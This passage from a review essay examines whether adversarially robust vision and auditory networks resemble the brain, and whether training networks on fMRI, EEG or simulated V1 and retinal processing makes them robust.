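McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested whether an attack on one model affected the others. They attacked the average predicted response of 50 reliable voxels in each area with a single gradient step at an ε of 5. Attacks on standard models had little effect on any other model. Attacks on robust models transferred somewhat better, though they still affected other models less than the one they targeted.

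A simple approximation helps to interpret this. For a small perturbation made by attacking model A, the change in model B's prediction is roughly

ε × (steepness of B) × cos θ

The steepness of B is the length of its gradient, which measures how fast its prediction can change. The angle between the two models' gradients is θ, so cos θ is 1 if both models are most sensitive to the same pixel pattern and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

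Suppose a standard model has a steepness of 0.8, a robust one has 0.1, and cos θ is 0.2. The table shows the resulting changes under two rules for choosing the attack size.

| Attack made on | Tested on | ε of 5 for both | ε chosen to change the attacked model by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.8 | 1.6 |

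At an equal ε, the attack on the robust model transfers eight times as strongly as the attack on the standard one. The angle between the gradients is the same in both directions, so the whole difference comes from the standard model's steepness. Some of the asymmetry that McNeal and Ratan Murty found may have the same cause, and that part would not be evidence of which model is closer to the brain.

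The second rule matters because the paper's strongest transfer results depend on it. The researchers enlarged each perturbation until it changed the attacked model's prediction by about 1. Robust models needed much larger perturbations, which transferred reliably, especially to other robust models. Random noise of the same size had less effect, so size alone can't explain the transfer. A stricter control would enlarge the standard models' perturbations to the same size. In the example, that would raise the effect on the robust model from 0.025 to 0.2.

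McNeal and Ratan Murty also avoided the problem of steepness by comparing only the directions in which the models were sensitive. For each model, they found the pixel patterns that most affected its predictions for the 50 voxels. These patterns hardly overlapped between standard models. They overlapped more between robust models, but only modestly between robust and standard ones. However, all the robust models used the same ResNet-50 design and the same kind of training, which could make them similar whether or not they resemble the brain.

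The better reason to take the robust models seriously is that their larger perturbations visibly changed what the pictures showed. Perturbations aimed at the face area made a picture look more like a face or less like one. Those meant to excite the scene area turned people into parts of the background, and those aimed at the body area emphasised or removed body parts. With standard networks, even the steadiest one, BLIP2, the altered pictures looked unchanged.

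### Showing optimised images to people

No participant saw any of these perturbed images, so the results describe models of cortex, not cortex itself. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge this and call for experiments.

The standard models would be easy to test because they predict very large effects. If the CLIP-based model were right about the perturbed face, the face area's response would change by more than the usual difference between its responses to a face and a landscape, which fMRI easily detects. A null result would therefore count against the model, whereas if the predicted effect were small, a null result might only mean that the scan was too noisy. The robust models predict little change at an ε of 5, so testing them would require larger, visible perturbations, with controls for visibility.

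Researchers have already run similar experiments with images that a model optimised from scratch. BrainDiVE, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, generates images that should strongly activate a chosen brain area. It uses an encoding model's gradients to guide a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures. In *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026), Henderson, Luo and colleagues showed BrainDiVE's images to 12 people whose data had not contributed to the encoding model.

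The images strongly activated the areas they targeted and revealed those areas' category preferences more clearly than natural images did. The group could also activate the fusiform face area and the occipital face area separately. An earlier fMRI study, *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection* (2023), had also found that optimised images evoked larger responses in the areas they targeted.

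Ratan Murty's laboratory has also tested the predictions of encoding models in the scanner. Koushik, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally distinct sub-regions of the parahippocampal place area*, used models to find pairs of images that should excite one part of the scene area and suppress another. A pre-registered experiment with 15 people confirmed the predictions. The front part preferred sparse layouts, and the back part preferred images full of objects and texture.

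The missing experiment is therefore feasible, but methods that work with whole images may not work with small perturbations. BrainDiVE can change everything in the picture, and its diffusion model keeps the result realistic. McNeal's slides suggest that this could make diffusion models good at producing realistic images but worse at controlling responses through small changes. Encoding models can also fail on less natural images. In a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), Ruolin Wang and colleagues reported that 126 models of the face, body and scene areas did not predict responses to synthetic images or videos.

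### Predicting the brain or decoding it

McNeal's comparison shows that robust models are steadier, but a steady model may still predict brain responses poorly. Studies comparing how well robust and standard networks fit the brain have produced conflicting results.

The first version of the project, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2024), found that adversarial training made encoding models less accurate. The 2025 paper describes robust and standard models as similarly accurate, so the loss is probably small. Neither version found that robust networks predict responses to photographs better than standard ones.

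In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from the brain to the network, and found an advantage for robust networks. They trained a linear decoder to turn fMRI responses into the 768 numbers with which CLIP represents an image. They then searched a set of images for the one whose representation best matched the decoder's output. They kept the decoder's design and training the same and changed only the target, from standard CLIP to one of four robust versions, two trained with the TeCoA method and two with FARE.

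The robust versions did better than standard CLIP in the four Natural Scenes Dataset participants whom the group analysed. The best one identified the right image 13% more often, in relative terms. They also did better on a second dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from the training data. Among the robust versions, TeCoA scored highest on correlation and RSA, while FARE identified the right image most often with the group's main decoder.

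This result and the earlier loss of accuracy could both be correct. Suppose a brain area responds equally to two independent features of an image, x and y. A standard network represents x, y and a third feature, a, that the area ignores, while a robust network represents only x. All three features have the same variance.

| | Standard network (x, y, a) | Robust network (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain's variance that the network predicts | 100% | 50% |
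| Share of the network's variance that the brain predicts | 67% | 100% |

An encoding model can give zero weight to a network feature that the brain does not use, so including that feature does no harm, but losing a feature that the brain does use lowers the model's accuracy. A decoder has to predict the unused feature from brain activity that carries no information about it, and the resulting errors make the right image harder to identify. RSA also penalizes the standard network for the unused feature if every unit has equal weight. Adversarial training could therefore reduce encoding accuracy and improve decoding by removing some features that the brain uses and more that it does not.

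A decoding advantage does not prove that the brain ignores the removed features. If the neurons that represent a removed feature are finely intermixed, the decoder would fail to recover it from fMRI even though the brain uses it. Repeating the comparison with recordings from many single neurons would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Agreement on individual images

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used such recordings with a different measure in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. The measure is designed to ignore features that do not matter for recognising objects. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, their method finds the weighted sum of responses that best separates the two, which gives every image a score on a scale from "car" to "plane". It then correlates the scores from two brains, or from a brain and a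 network.

It computes the correlation separately within each category, because any two systems that can tell cars from planes will agree on which images score high, and mixing the categories would automatically produce a high correlation. Among the cars, a high correlation means the same cars have the most plane-like scores in both systems.

Noise lowers these correlations, so Qian and colleagues divide each one by its noise ceiling, the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the monkey's and the network's scores. They estimate each reliability by splitting the neurons or network units into two halves and comparing the scores from each half. If the measured correlation is 0.24, for example, and the reliabilities are 0.64 for the monkey and 1 for the network, the noise ceiling is 0.8 and the corrected correlation is 0.24/0.8, or 0.30.

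The data were responses from V4 and IT in two macaques to 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. Each monkey contributed 100 neurons.

| Comparison | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
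| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The gap between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that adversarial training reduces the networks' agreement with the monkeys, especially with only two monkeys, but the training clearly did not increase it. The adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on ordinary photographs does not obviously explain this, because among the 43 standard networks, the less accurate ones agreed with the monkeys more.

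The figure of 0.69 also affects how to interpret the transfer results, because robust networks with different designs agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the monkeys. Attacks may therefore transfer between robust models because adversarial training makes the networks similar to one another. Researchers need brain data to tell whether it also makes them similar to the brain.

Qian's result can be reconciled with the monkey experiments in which robust networks controlled IT neurons better, because those experiments tested responses to changes made to a photograph, while Qian's method compares responses to different photographs. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, in *Comparing image representations*, point out that two systems can arrange natural images similarly and still differ sharply in their sensitivity to small distortions. Two systems can also have similar sensitivity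 to small distortions but arrange natural images differently. Adversarial training limits how much a network reacts to a small change in a car, and it can do this without changing which cars the network represents as most plane-like.

### Stimuli that separate the models

An experiment with natural stimuli may fail to find a difference between two models because their predictions are nearly the same. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) show this with sounds in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*. They fitted two encoding models to fMRI responses from the auditory cortex of 30 people, one based on a network trained to recognise spoken words in background noise and the other on a robust version of that network. For natural sounds, the two models were about equally accurate, and their predictions were almost as strongly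 correlated with each other as the data allowed.

If the two models' predictions have a correlation of ρ, the difference in their accuracy is

r₁ − r₂ = √(2 − 2ρ) × c

where r₁ and r₂ are each model's correlation with the brain, and c is the correlation between the brain's response and the difference between the two (standardised) predictions. Suppose c is 0.3. With ρ at 0.95, the models' accuracies differ by only 0.09, which a noisy scan could easily miss. With ρ at 0, they differ by 0.42.

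Skrill and colleagues therefore synthesised sounds that pushed this correlation towards zero. They minimised

L = Σᵢ { [covᵢ(standard, robust)]² + ½ [varᵢ(standard) − Vᵢ]² + ½ [varᵢ(robust) − Vᵢ]² }

The sum runs over voxels. The first term falls as the covariance between the two models' predictions approaches zero. The other terms keep the predicted responses varied enough to stand out from scanner noise. The target variance Vᵢ is five times that for natural sounds. The result was a mixture of speech-like sounds, shifting tones and bursts of noise.

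The group then scanned six new people. The two models again did about equally well on natural sounds. On the synthesised sounds, the robust model remained accurate, while the standard model's accuracy fell almost to zero. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), the fuller version of the study, reports a substantial advantage for the robust model in every region of auditory cortex tested.

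Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to the experiment that McNeal's work lacks, although it concerns hearing. Where the two models disagreed, human brain responses followed the robust model's predictions. The test was probably harder for the standard model, because the synthesis procedure could use that model's fragile directions to change its predictions. The result is therefore good evidence that the standard model has sensitivities the cortex lacks, but it does not show that the model is worse at predicting responses to ordinary sounds. The comparison also covers only one pair of networks.

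Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* examined artificial sounds that evoke nearly the same activity in a network as a natural sound does. People generally recognised these sounds better when they were generated from adversarially trained networks. Training with random perturbations gave no such benefit.

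*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images* extends the Natural Scenes Dataset with the same eight people's responses to 284 synthetic images. These responses reveal differences between models of vision that responses to natural images do not, and the models' predictions get worse the further an image is from those used to fit them. Fitting robust and standard networks to the original dataset's photographs and testing them on the synthetic images would be an easy first step towards repeating Skrill's comparison in vision.

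### Different kinds of robustness

Some of the disagreement arises because studies use "robust" to mean different things. In *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared 70 networks trained on ImageNet by their effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on unusual images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. They did not measure resistance to attack. For example, if networks that get 76% of ordinary photographs right usually get 40% of sketches right, a network that gets 76% of the photographs and 46% of the sketches right has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

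Choksi and colleagues used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI data. In V1 and V2, networks that were more robust to changes in texture were more similar to the brain, whether participants saw natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, similarity to the brain was related to effective robustness only for synthetic images. Photographs alone would not have revealed this relationship, much as natural sounds obscured the difference between Skrill's models. But a network can perform well on sketches and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so this result does not show that adversarial training makes networks more like the brain.

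Whether robust networks fit better also depends on the brain benchmark. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated networks' accuracy under attack with their scores on many tests of similarity to brains and behaviour. The six tests with the strongest positive correlations all measured selectivity for texture. An average over many tests could therefore hide a strong relationship with one property of vision, or suggest a broad resemblance where only that property matches.

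Adversarial training also varies between studies. McNeal and Ratan Murty's main robust networks were trained against perturbations with a limit on the total squared change. Qian's came from RobustBench, a public ranking whose attacks on ImageNet networks limit the change to each pixel. Gaziv's group found that networks trained with a limit on total squared change were better at changing what people see, so the kind of limit might help explain why Qian found no benefit. It can't be the whole explanation, because Bok's robust versions of CLIP were trained with per-pixel limits of 2/255 and 4/255 and still improved decoding.

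To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare networks with the same design and training images, some with standard training, some trained on random noise and some trained against each kind of attack at several strengths. They could then measure encoding, decoding and agreement on individual images in the same people, using both photographs and images on which the networks' predictions disagree. If adversarial training makes networks more like visual cortex in general, the robust networks should do better on all these measures. If it mainly removes features that the brain ignores, they should do better at decoding and on the images on which predictions disagree, but no better at predicting responses to photographs.

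## Whether training a network on brain data makes it robust

Comparing a trained network with the brain can show that they represent images similarly, but not whether that similarity protects the network against attacks. Several groups have therefore trained networks to represent images more as visual cortex does. If people withstand adversarial images because of how visual cortex represents them, these networks should be harder to fool.

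### Guiding a network with predicted brain responses

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), revised in 2025 as *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao, Ma and colleagues trained networks on brain data from one visual area at a time. The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, mainly from one participant. Training a classifier takes far more photographs than anyone has seen in a scanner, so they used predicted responses instead of measured ones.

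1. For each brain area, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict the participant's response to a photograph, using 8,859 photographs. They then froze this predictor.
2. They ran the predictor on photographs from 50 ImageNet categories to estimate how the area would have responded to them.
3. They trained a second ResNet-18 on the same ImageNet photographs. It had two outputs, one for the category and one for the area's predicted response.
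4. They removed the second output and attacked the classifier.

The second network minimises the average over photographs of

classification loss + α · ‖ n(x) − g(x) ‖²

where n(x) is the network's own estimate of the brain response to photograph x, g(x) is the frozen predictor's estimate, and α sets how much the brain term counts. Both outputs read from the same final layer of features, so the brain term changes the features that the classifier uses.

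The group made seven such networks, one each for V1, V2, V4 and four later areas: VO and PHC on the underside of the brain, and LO and TO on its side. Under PGD attacks, all seven kept more of their accuracy than networks without brain guidance. The gain was smallest with V1 and V2, larger with V4, larger still with LO, VO and PHC, and largest with TO. The order was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard battery that combines white-box and query attacks. It also held for image captioning and for the small pictures of CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller.

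The size of the gains is harder to judge than their ranking. Shao and colleagues plot each network's accuracy under attack as a fraction of its own accuracy on clean images. By this measure, a network that falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.25 and one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 0.30, although the second gets fewer attacked images right. The attacks were also fairly weak. One analysis averaged over attacks capped at about 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8 brightness levels, while the usual cap for ImageNet is 4.

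### Whether later areas really protect more

The order of the areas is the paper's most interesting result because it fits the idea that the ventral stream makes representations more stable step by step. But the scanner measured some areas better than others. In the main participant, 43% of the variance in TO's responses came from the images rather than noise, compared with 29% to 32% in the other six areas. The predictor for TO was also the most accurate. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why TO did best. TO is also an odd candidate for the top of an object-recognition hierarchy, since it is known mainly for responding to motion.

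Data quality probably does not explain the whole ranking of brain areas. The group repeated the analysis with three more participants. The exact ranking varied across the four, but later areas consistently improved robustness more than V1 and V2, even where the V1 and V2 data were cleaner. Among the later areas, however, better data did go with more robustness. Adding noise to the later areas' recordings until all the predictors were equally accurate would show how much of the ranking remains.

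### What the control networks rule out

Shao and colleagues trained four control networks. One had no brain term, and another learned to copy the output of a predictor with random weights. The last two used the trained V1 and TO predictors, but paired each photograph with the predicted response to a different photograph. All four were about equally easy to fool, so adding a second output does not by itself make a network robust.

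The shuffled controls are a limited test because shuffling removes both the brain's information about the images and any reason to learn a second set of image features. Suppose one part of the brain response is +1 for dogs and −1 for birds. After shuffling, half of the dog photographs come with +1 and half with −1. If the network outputs o for a dog, its average squared error is ½(1 − o)² + ½(1 + o)² = 1 + o², which is lowest when o is 0. The same holds for birds, so the network does best by outputting 0 for every picture. The untrained predictor does give each photograph its own target, but its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about objects.

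No control used a target as rich and well organised as the brain's that came from another source. An experimenter could take a late layer of an ordinary object-recognition network, match its number of dimensions and the variance along each one to those of TO, and fit a predictor to it with the same 8,859 photographs. If training a network to copy this target gave the same robustness, the benefit would come from learning a second, object-related description of each image, and the brain would be only one possible source of such descriptions. If the brain target worked better, that would be much stronger evidence that cortex represents images in a way that protects people from adversarial changes.

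Another possibility is that brain guidance only makes the network smoother, meaning that its loss changes more slowly as the pixels change. The guided networks were smoother, and smoothness increased with later guiding areas, except that V2 was slightly out of order. To separate the effect of smoothness from that of brain content, the group trained five more networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so that they covered a similar range of smoothness. When tested on pictures that combined, for example, the outline of a llama with the texture of broccoli, these networks relied less on shape than the networks guided by later areas did.

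At equal smoothness, the guided networks also resisted transfer attacks better than the weight-decay networks. But those attacks were designed against the unguided network, which represents images much as the weight-decay networks do. Attacks tend to transfer between similar networks, so any training that made a network less like the unguided one might improve its resistance to them, whether or not it made the network more like the brain. White-box attacks on guided and weight-decay networks of equal smoothness would be a fairer test.

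### Coarse and fine detail

Shao and colleagues have since looked for the property that the guided networks take from the brain. Shao (2025) sets out two candidates in *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness with deep learning*. One is that later areas separate the response patterns for different objects more cleanly. Shao, Zhou and Beck also favour this account in their talk *Human Visual Robustness Emerges from Manifold Disentanglement in the Ventral Visual Stream*. The other is that brain guidance changes which scale of detail the network relies on.

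Scale here means spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry the broad light and dark regions of an image, and high frequencies carry its finest detail. One theory is that people are robust because they rely on low frequencies, while networks rely on fine detail that an attacker can easily disturb. Other work found that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow band of middle frequencies, called the human channel.

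Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*. They used attacks to find which frequencies each guided network depended on. Networks guided by later areas relied more on low frequencies and on the human channel, and less on high frequencies. They then gave unguided networks the same preferences, either by filtering the training images or by adding noise that masked particular frequencies. None of these networks became more robust or represented images in a more human-like way. The full paper, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), again finds that the guided networks do better than random and shuffled controls.

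A preference for coarse or middle frequencies is not enough to make a network robust, though it could still be necessary. To test that, an experimenter would have to train a network guided by brain data while forcing it to keep using fine detail, and see whether the gain in robustness disappears.

### Training on EEG

In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used measured EEG responses instead of predicted fMRI ones. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs from 1,654 categories while electrodes recorded activity from the back of the head. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to name the category of each photograph and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over one second. They tried 24 designs, which differed in how the EEG output was built and which stages of the network it read from. They trained each design on each participant's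 data from three random starts, which gave 720 networks.

Every design became more robust on average, by about 1 to 8 percentage points depending on the design and the attack, but the attacks were very weak. For the attack that capped the change to each pixel, the group averaged the gains over ten caps, seven of which were about a quarter of a brightness level or less.

Networks trained on shuffled EEG or on random numbers also gained some robustness, though less than the best network trained on the real recordings. Guo, Choksi and colleagues point out that earlier studies that trained networks on recordings from animals found the same. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the brain's response to the particular image, such as training with a noisy second task.

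The group's best evidence for a brain-specific benefit is that designs that predicted the EEG more accurately also gained more robustness. Prediction accuracy around 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared accounted for 53% to 61% of the variance in gains across the 24 designs. But the designs also differ in how much of the network the EEG task can alter. An EEG output connected to more stages may both predict the signal better and regularise the network more, which would produce the same correlation even if the brain content gave no protection. Repeating the analysis with shuffled EEG would help distinguish these explanations. If the brain content is protective, the designs that gain most from real EEG should lose their advantage.

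### A simulated V1 and the strength of the attack

An earlier approach built the brain's processing into the network instead of training it on brain recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first stage of a network with a fixed model of V1. The model first applies filters that respond to edges of particular orientations and sizes, in the proportions that physiologists have measured in monkeys. It then imitates two types of V1 cell and adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, as in real neurons. The rest of the network learns in the usual way.

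In this study, the group tested its method and adversarial training on the same attacks, so the two can be compared directly. The last row is derived from the changes the group reported when it removed the noise.

| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Blur, noise and similar damage | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
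| With the V1 model | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| With the V1 model, without noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |

The V1 model is nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network, and it loses much less accuracy on clean images. Both methods raise accuracy under attack by about 35 points, compared with at most 8 for EEG training, although the two studies used different attacks and categories. But in the comparison between the V1 model and adversarial training, the attacks that capped the change to each pixel allowed at most one brightness level, and the adversarially trained network had been trained to resist changes of four. At four levels, it would probably be clearly more accurate than the V1 model.

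Most of the gain depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack is only about 4 points above that of the standard network. Noise can make a network seem more robust than it is by causing gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the gradient is misleading, although images that fool the network still exist nearby. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients computed with different noise at every step of the attack, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew stronger.

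*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* leaves out all seven networks with the V1 model because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. It suggests that their robustness may have been overestimated, but a test that fails to run does not measure their true accuracy. Dapello's group provided better evidence by training the network with noise and switching the noise off before the attack. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, even though there was no longer any random noise to confuse the attacker. The noise therefore seems to have helped the later layers learn more robust features, as well as making the network harder to attack.

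Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 improved robustness less than half as much as the complete V1 model did, averaged over attacks and other image damage. The versions of the V1 model with and without noise predicted the responses of real V1 neurons about equally well, but the version with noise was far more robust, so the match to biology does not explain the difference in robustness.

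### Whether more brain-like networks are more robust

Dapello's group had built the V1 model because, among 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in monkey V1 were also more accurate under weak attacks (r = 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a larger survey, found a much weaker relationship. It compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks and attacked each network with AutoAttack. For each type of benchmark, the table shows how much of the variance in accuracy under attack the average score explained.

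| Type of benchmark | Budget of 0.25 levels | 0.5 levels | 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary and damaged images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At one brightness level, none of these relationships was statistically significant. At the two smaller budgets, accuracy on unperturbed images predicted robustness better than similarity to the brain did. The fMRI benchmarks tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness of all the brain benchmarks, which counts somewhat against the idea that fMRI responses contain information that could make a network robust.

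The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Dapello's correlation used neurons' responses to textures and noise patterns, not to photographs of objects. In the larger survey, the brain benchmark with the strongest positive correlation at one brightness level measured V2 responses to natural textures. Both results could therefore reflect how a network processes texture.

The survey also found that when networks are arranged by their benchmark scores, robust ones form a tight cluster while fragile ones are scattered. Its interpretation is that a particular kind of similarity to biological vision leads to robustness. But robust networks may resemble one another because they had similar training, as Qian and colleagues' comparison with monkey neurons suggested. A survey of trained networks cannot distinguish these explanations, which is why experiments that change the training are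 useful.

### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider every possible image that a network would label "cat" with a probability above 0.9. They argue that this set spreads in so many directions that it passes close to almost any other image, so a small perturbation is enough to move a photograph of a dog into it. Their theory suggests that brain guidance would have to reduce the number of these directions to make a network robust.

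To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

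| Images in one category | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Accepted by a standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A simple geometric model shows why the set's dimension could matter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the set is a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set is at least about (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this lower bound is about 510 when d is 10 but only 2 when d is 3,060. In the second case, any distance beyond the bound depends on the ellipsoid's size.

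The pattern held in 18 real networks trained on CIFAR-10. Those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people. Some resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the categories with the lowest dimension.

Part of this agreement follows from the method, however. Random noise varies about equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to the number of pixel values. If a fragile network classifies a noise image as a cat after a tiny change, the sampled images are still nearly pure noise, so their ratio is high. A robust network requires larger changes, which lower the ratio. The measured dimension, the distance to the set and the accuracy under attack therefore all partly reflect how much an image must change before the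 network classifies it differently. The results describe the fragility, but they do not show that high dimension causes it.

The human side of the comparison is weaker still. Instead of testing people, Salvatore and colleagues used the variety among photographs of cats to represent everything a person would call a cat. But people also recognise cats in drawings and through visible noise. If a person still sees a cat after any small change to any of the 3,072 pixel values, the set of images the person accepts extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. That set could still have a low participation ratio, since the variation in most directions might be small. A fairer comparison would start from the same photographs for people and networks, and measure how much each image can be changed in many directions before the answer changes.

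The theory can be tested on Shao's networks. If brain guidance works by making categories more compact, the participation ratio should fall steadily from the network guided by V1 to the one guided by TO. It should not fall in a network guided by an equally rich target that gives no robustness.

### Protection before the signal reaches cortex

All these approaches base the protection on cortex or on features that resemble it. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* that some of the protection arises in the eye. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. In the retina, they let current flow from more active light receptors to less active ones, which smooths out differences between them.

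The group simulated one receptor per pixel. The voltage V of each receptor follows

c · dV/dt = −g_L(V − E) + Σ g_gap(V_neighbour − V) + I

where c is the cell's capacitance, I is the current produced by light, the first term on the right pulls the voltage back to its resting value E, and the sum adds the current from neighbouring receptors. The strength of the connections, g_gap, sets the amount of smoothing. After simulating 300 milliseconds, they passed each receptor's peak voltage to an ordinary network and trained that network on grey CIFAR-10 images.

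Under PGD attacks of up to about 8 brightness levels, three networks with this retinal filter labelled 44%, 48% and 68% of images correctly. Accuracy was about 10% with two simpler ways of cleaning up the images, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. When the training images also had random black and white pixels added, accuracy with the filter rose to between 69% and 85%.

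The group computed the adversarial images for these figures without the filter and applied it afterwards, so the attacker did not know about it. When they let the gradient pass through the filter, the attacks succeeded and the advantage disappeared. Suppose, for example, that the filter averages neighbouring pixels in pairs. A perturbation of +8 on one pixel and −8 on the next averages to zero, but an attacker who knows about the filter can change both pixels by +8, so that the average change is still 8.

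This also fits Shao's finding that a bias toward low frequencies did not make networks robust. Smoothing removes fine patterns, but an attacker can switch to coarser ones.

Yue and colleagues point out that cortex sends no signals back to the retina, and suggest that this protects the eye just as blocking the gradient protected their network. The comparison fails because an attacker needs only a good description of the retina, not signals from cortex, and their own simulation is a first step toward such a description.

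The proposal is more convincing as an explanation of ordinary experiments on people. Most of the images in those experiments were made by attacking networks without a retina, so the eye may have smoothed away some of the perturbation before it reached V1. Elsayed and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a model of the eye's blurring to the networks they attacked, and their images did influence people. The monkey recordings show that the eye's protection is limited, since perturbations too faint for people to see still changed the firing of IT neurons.
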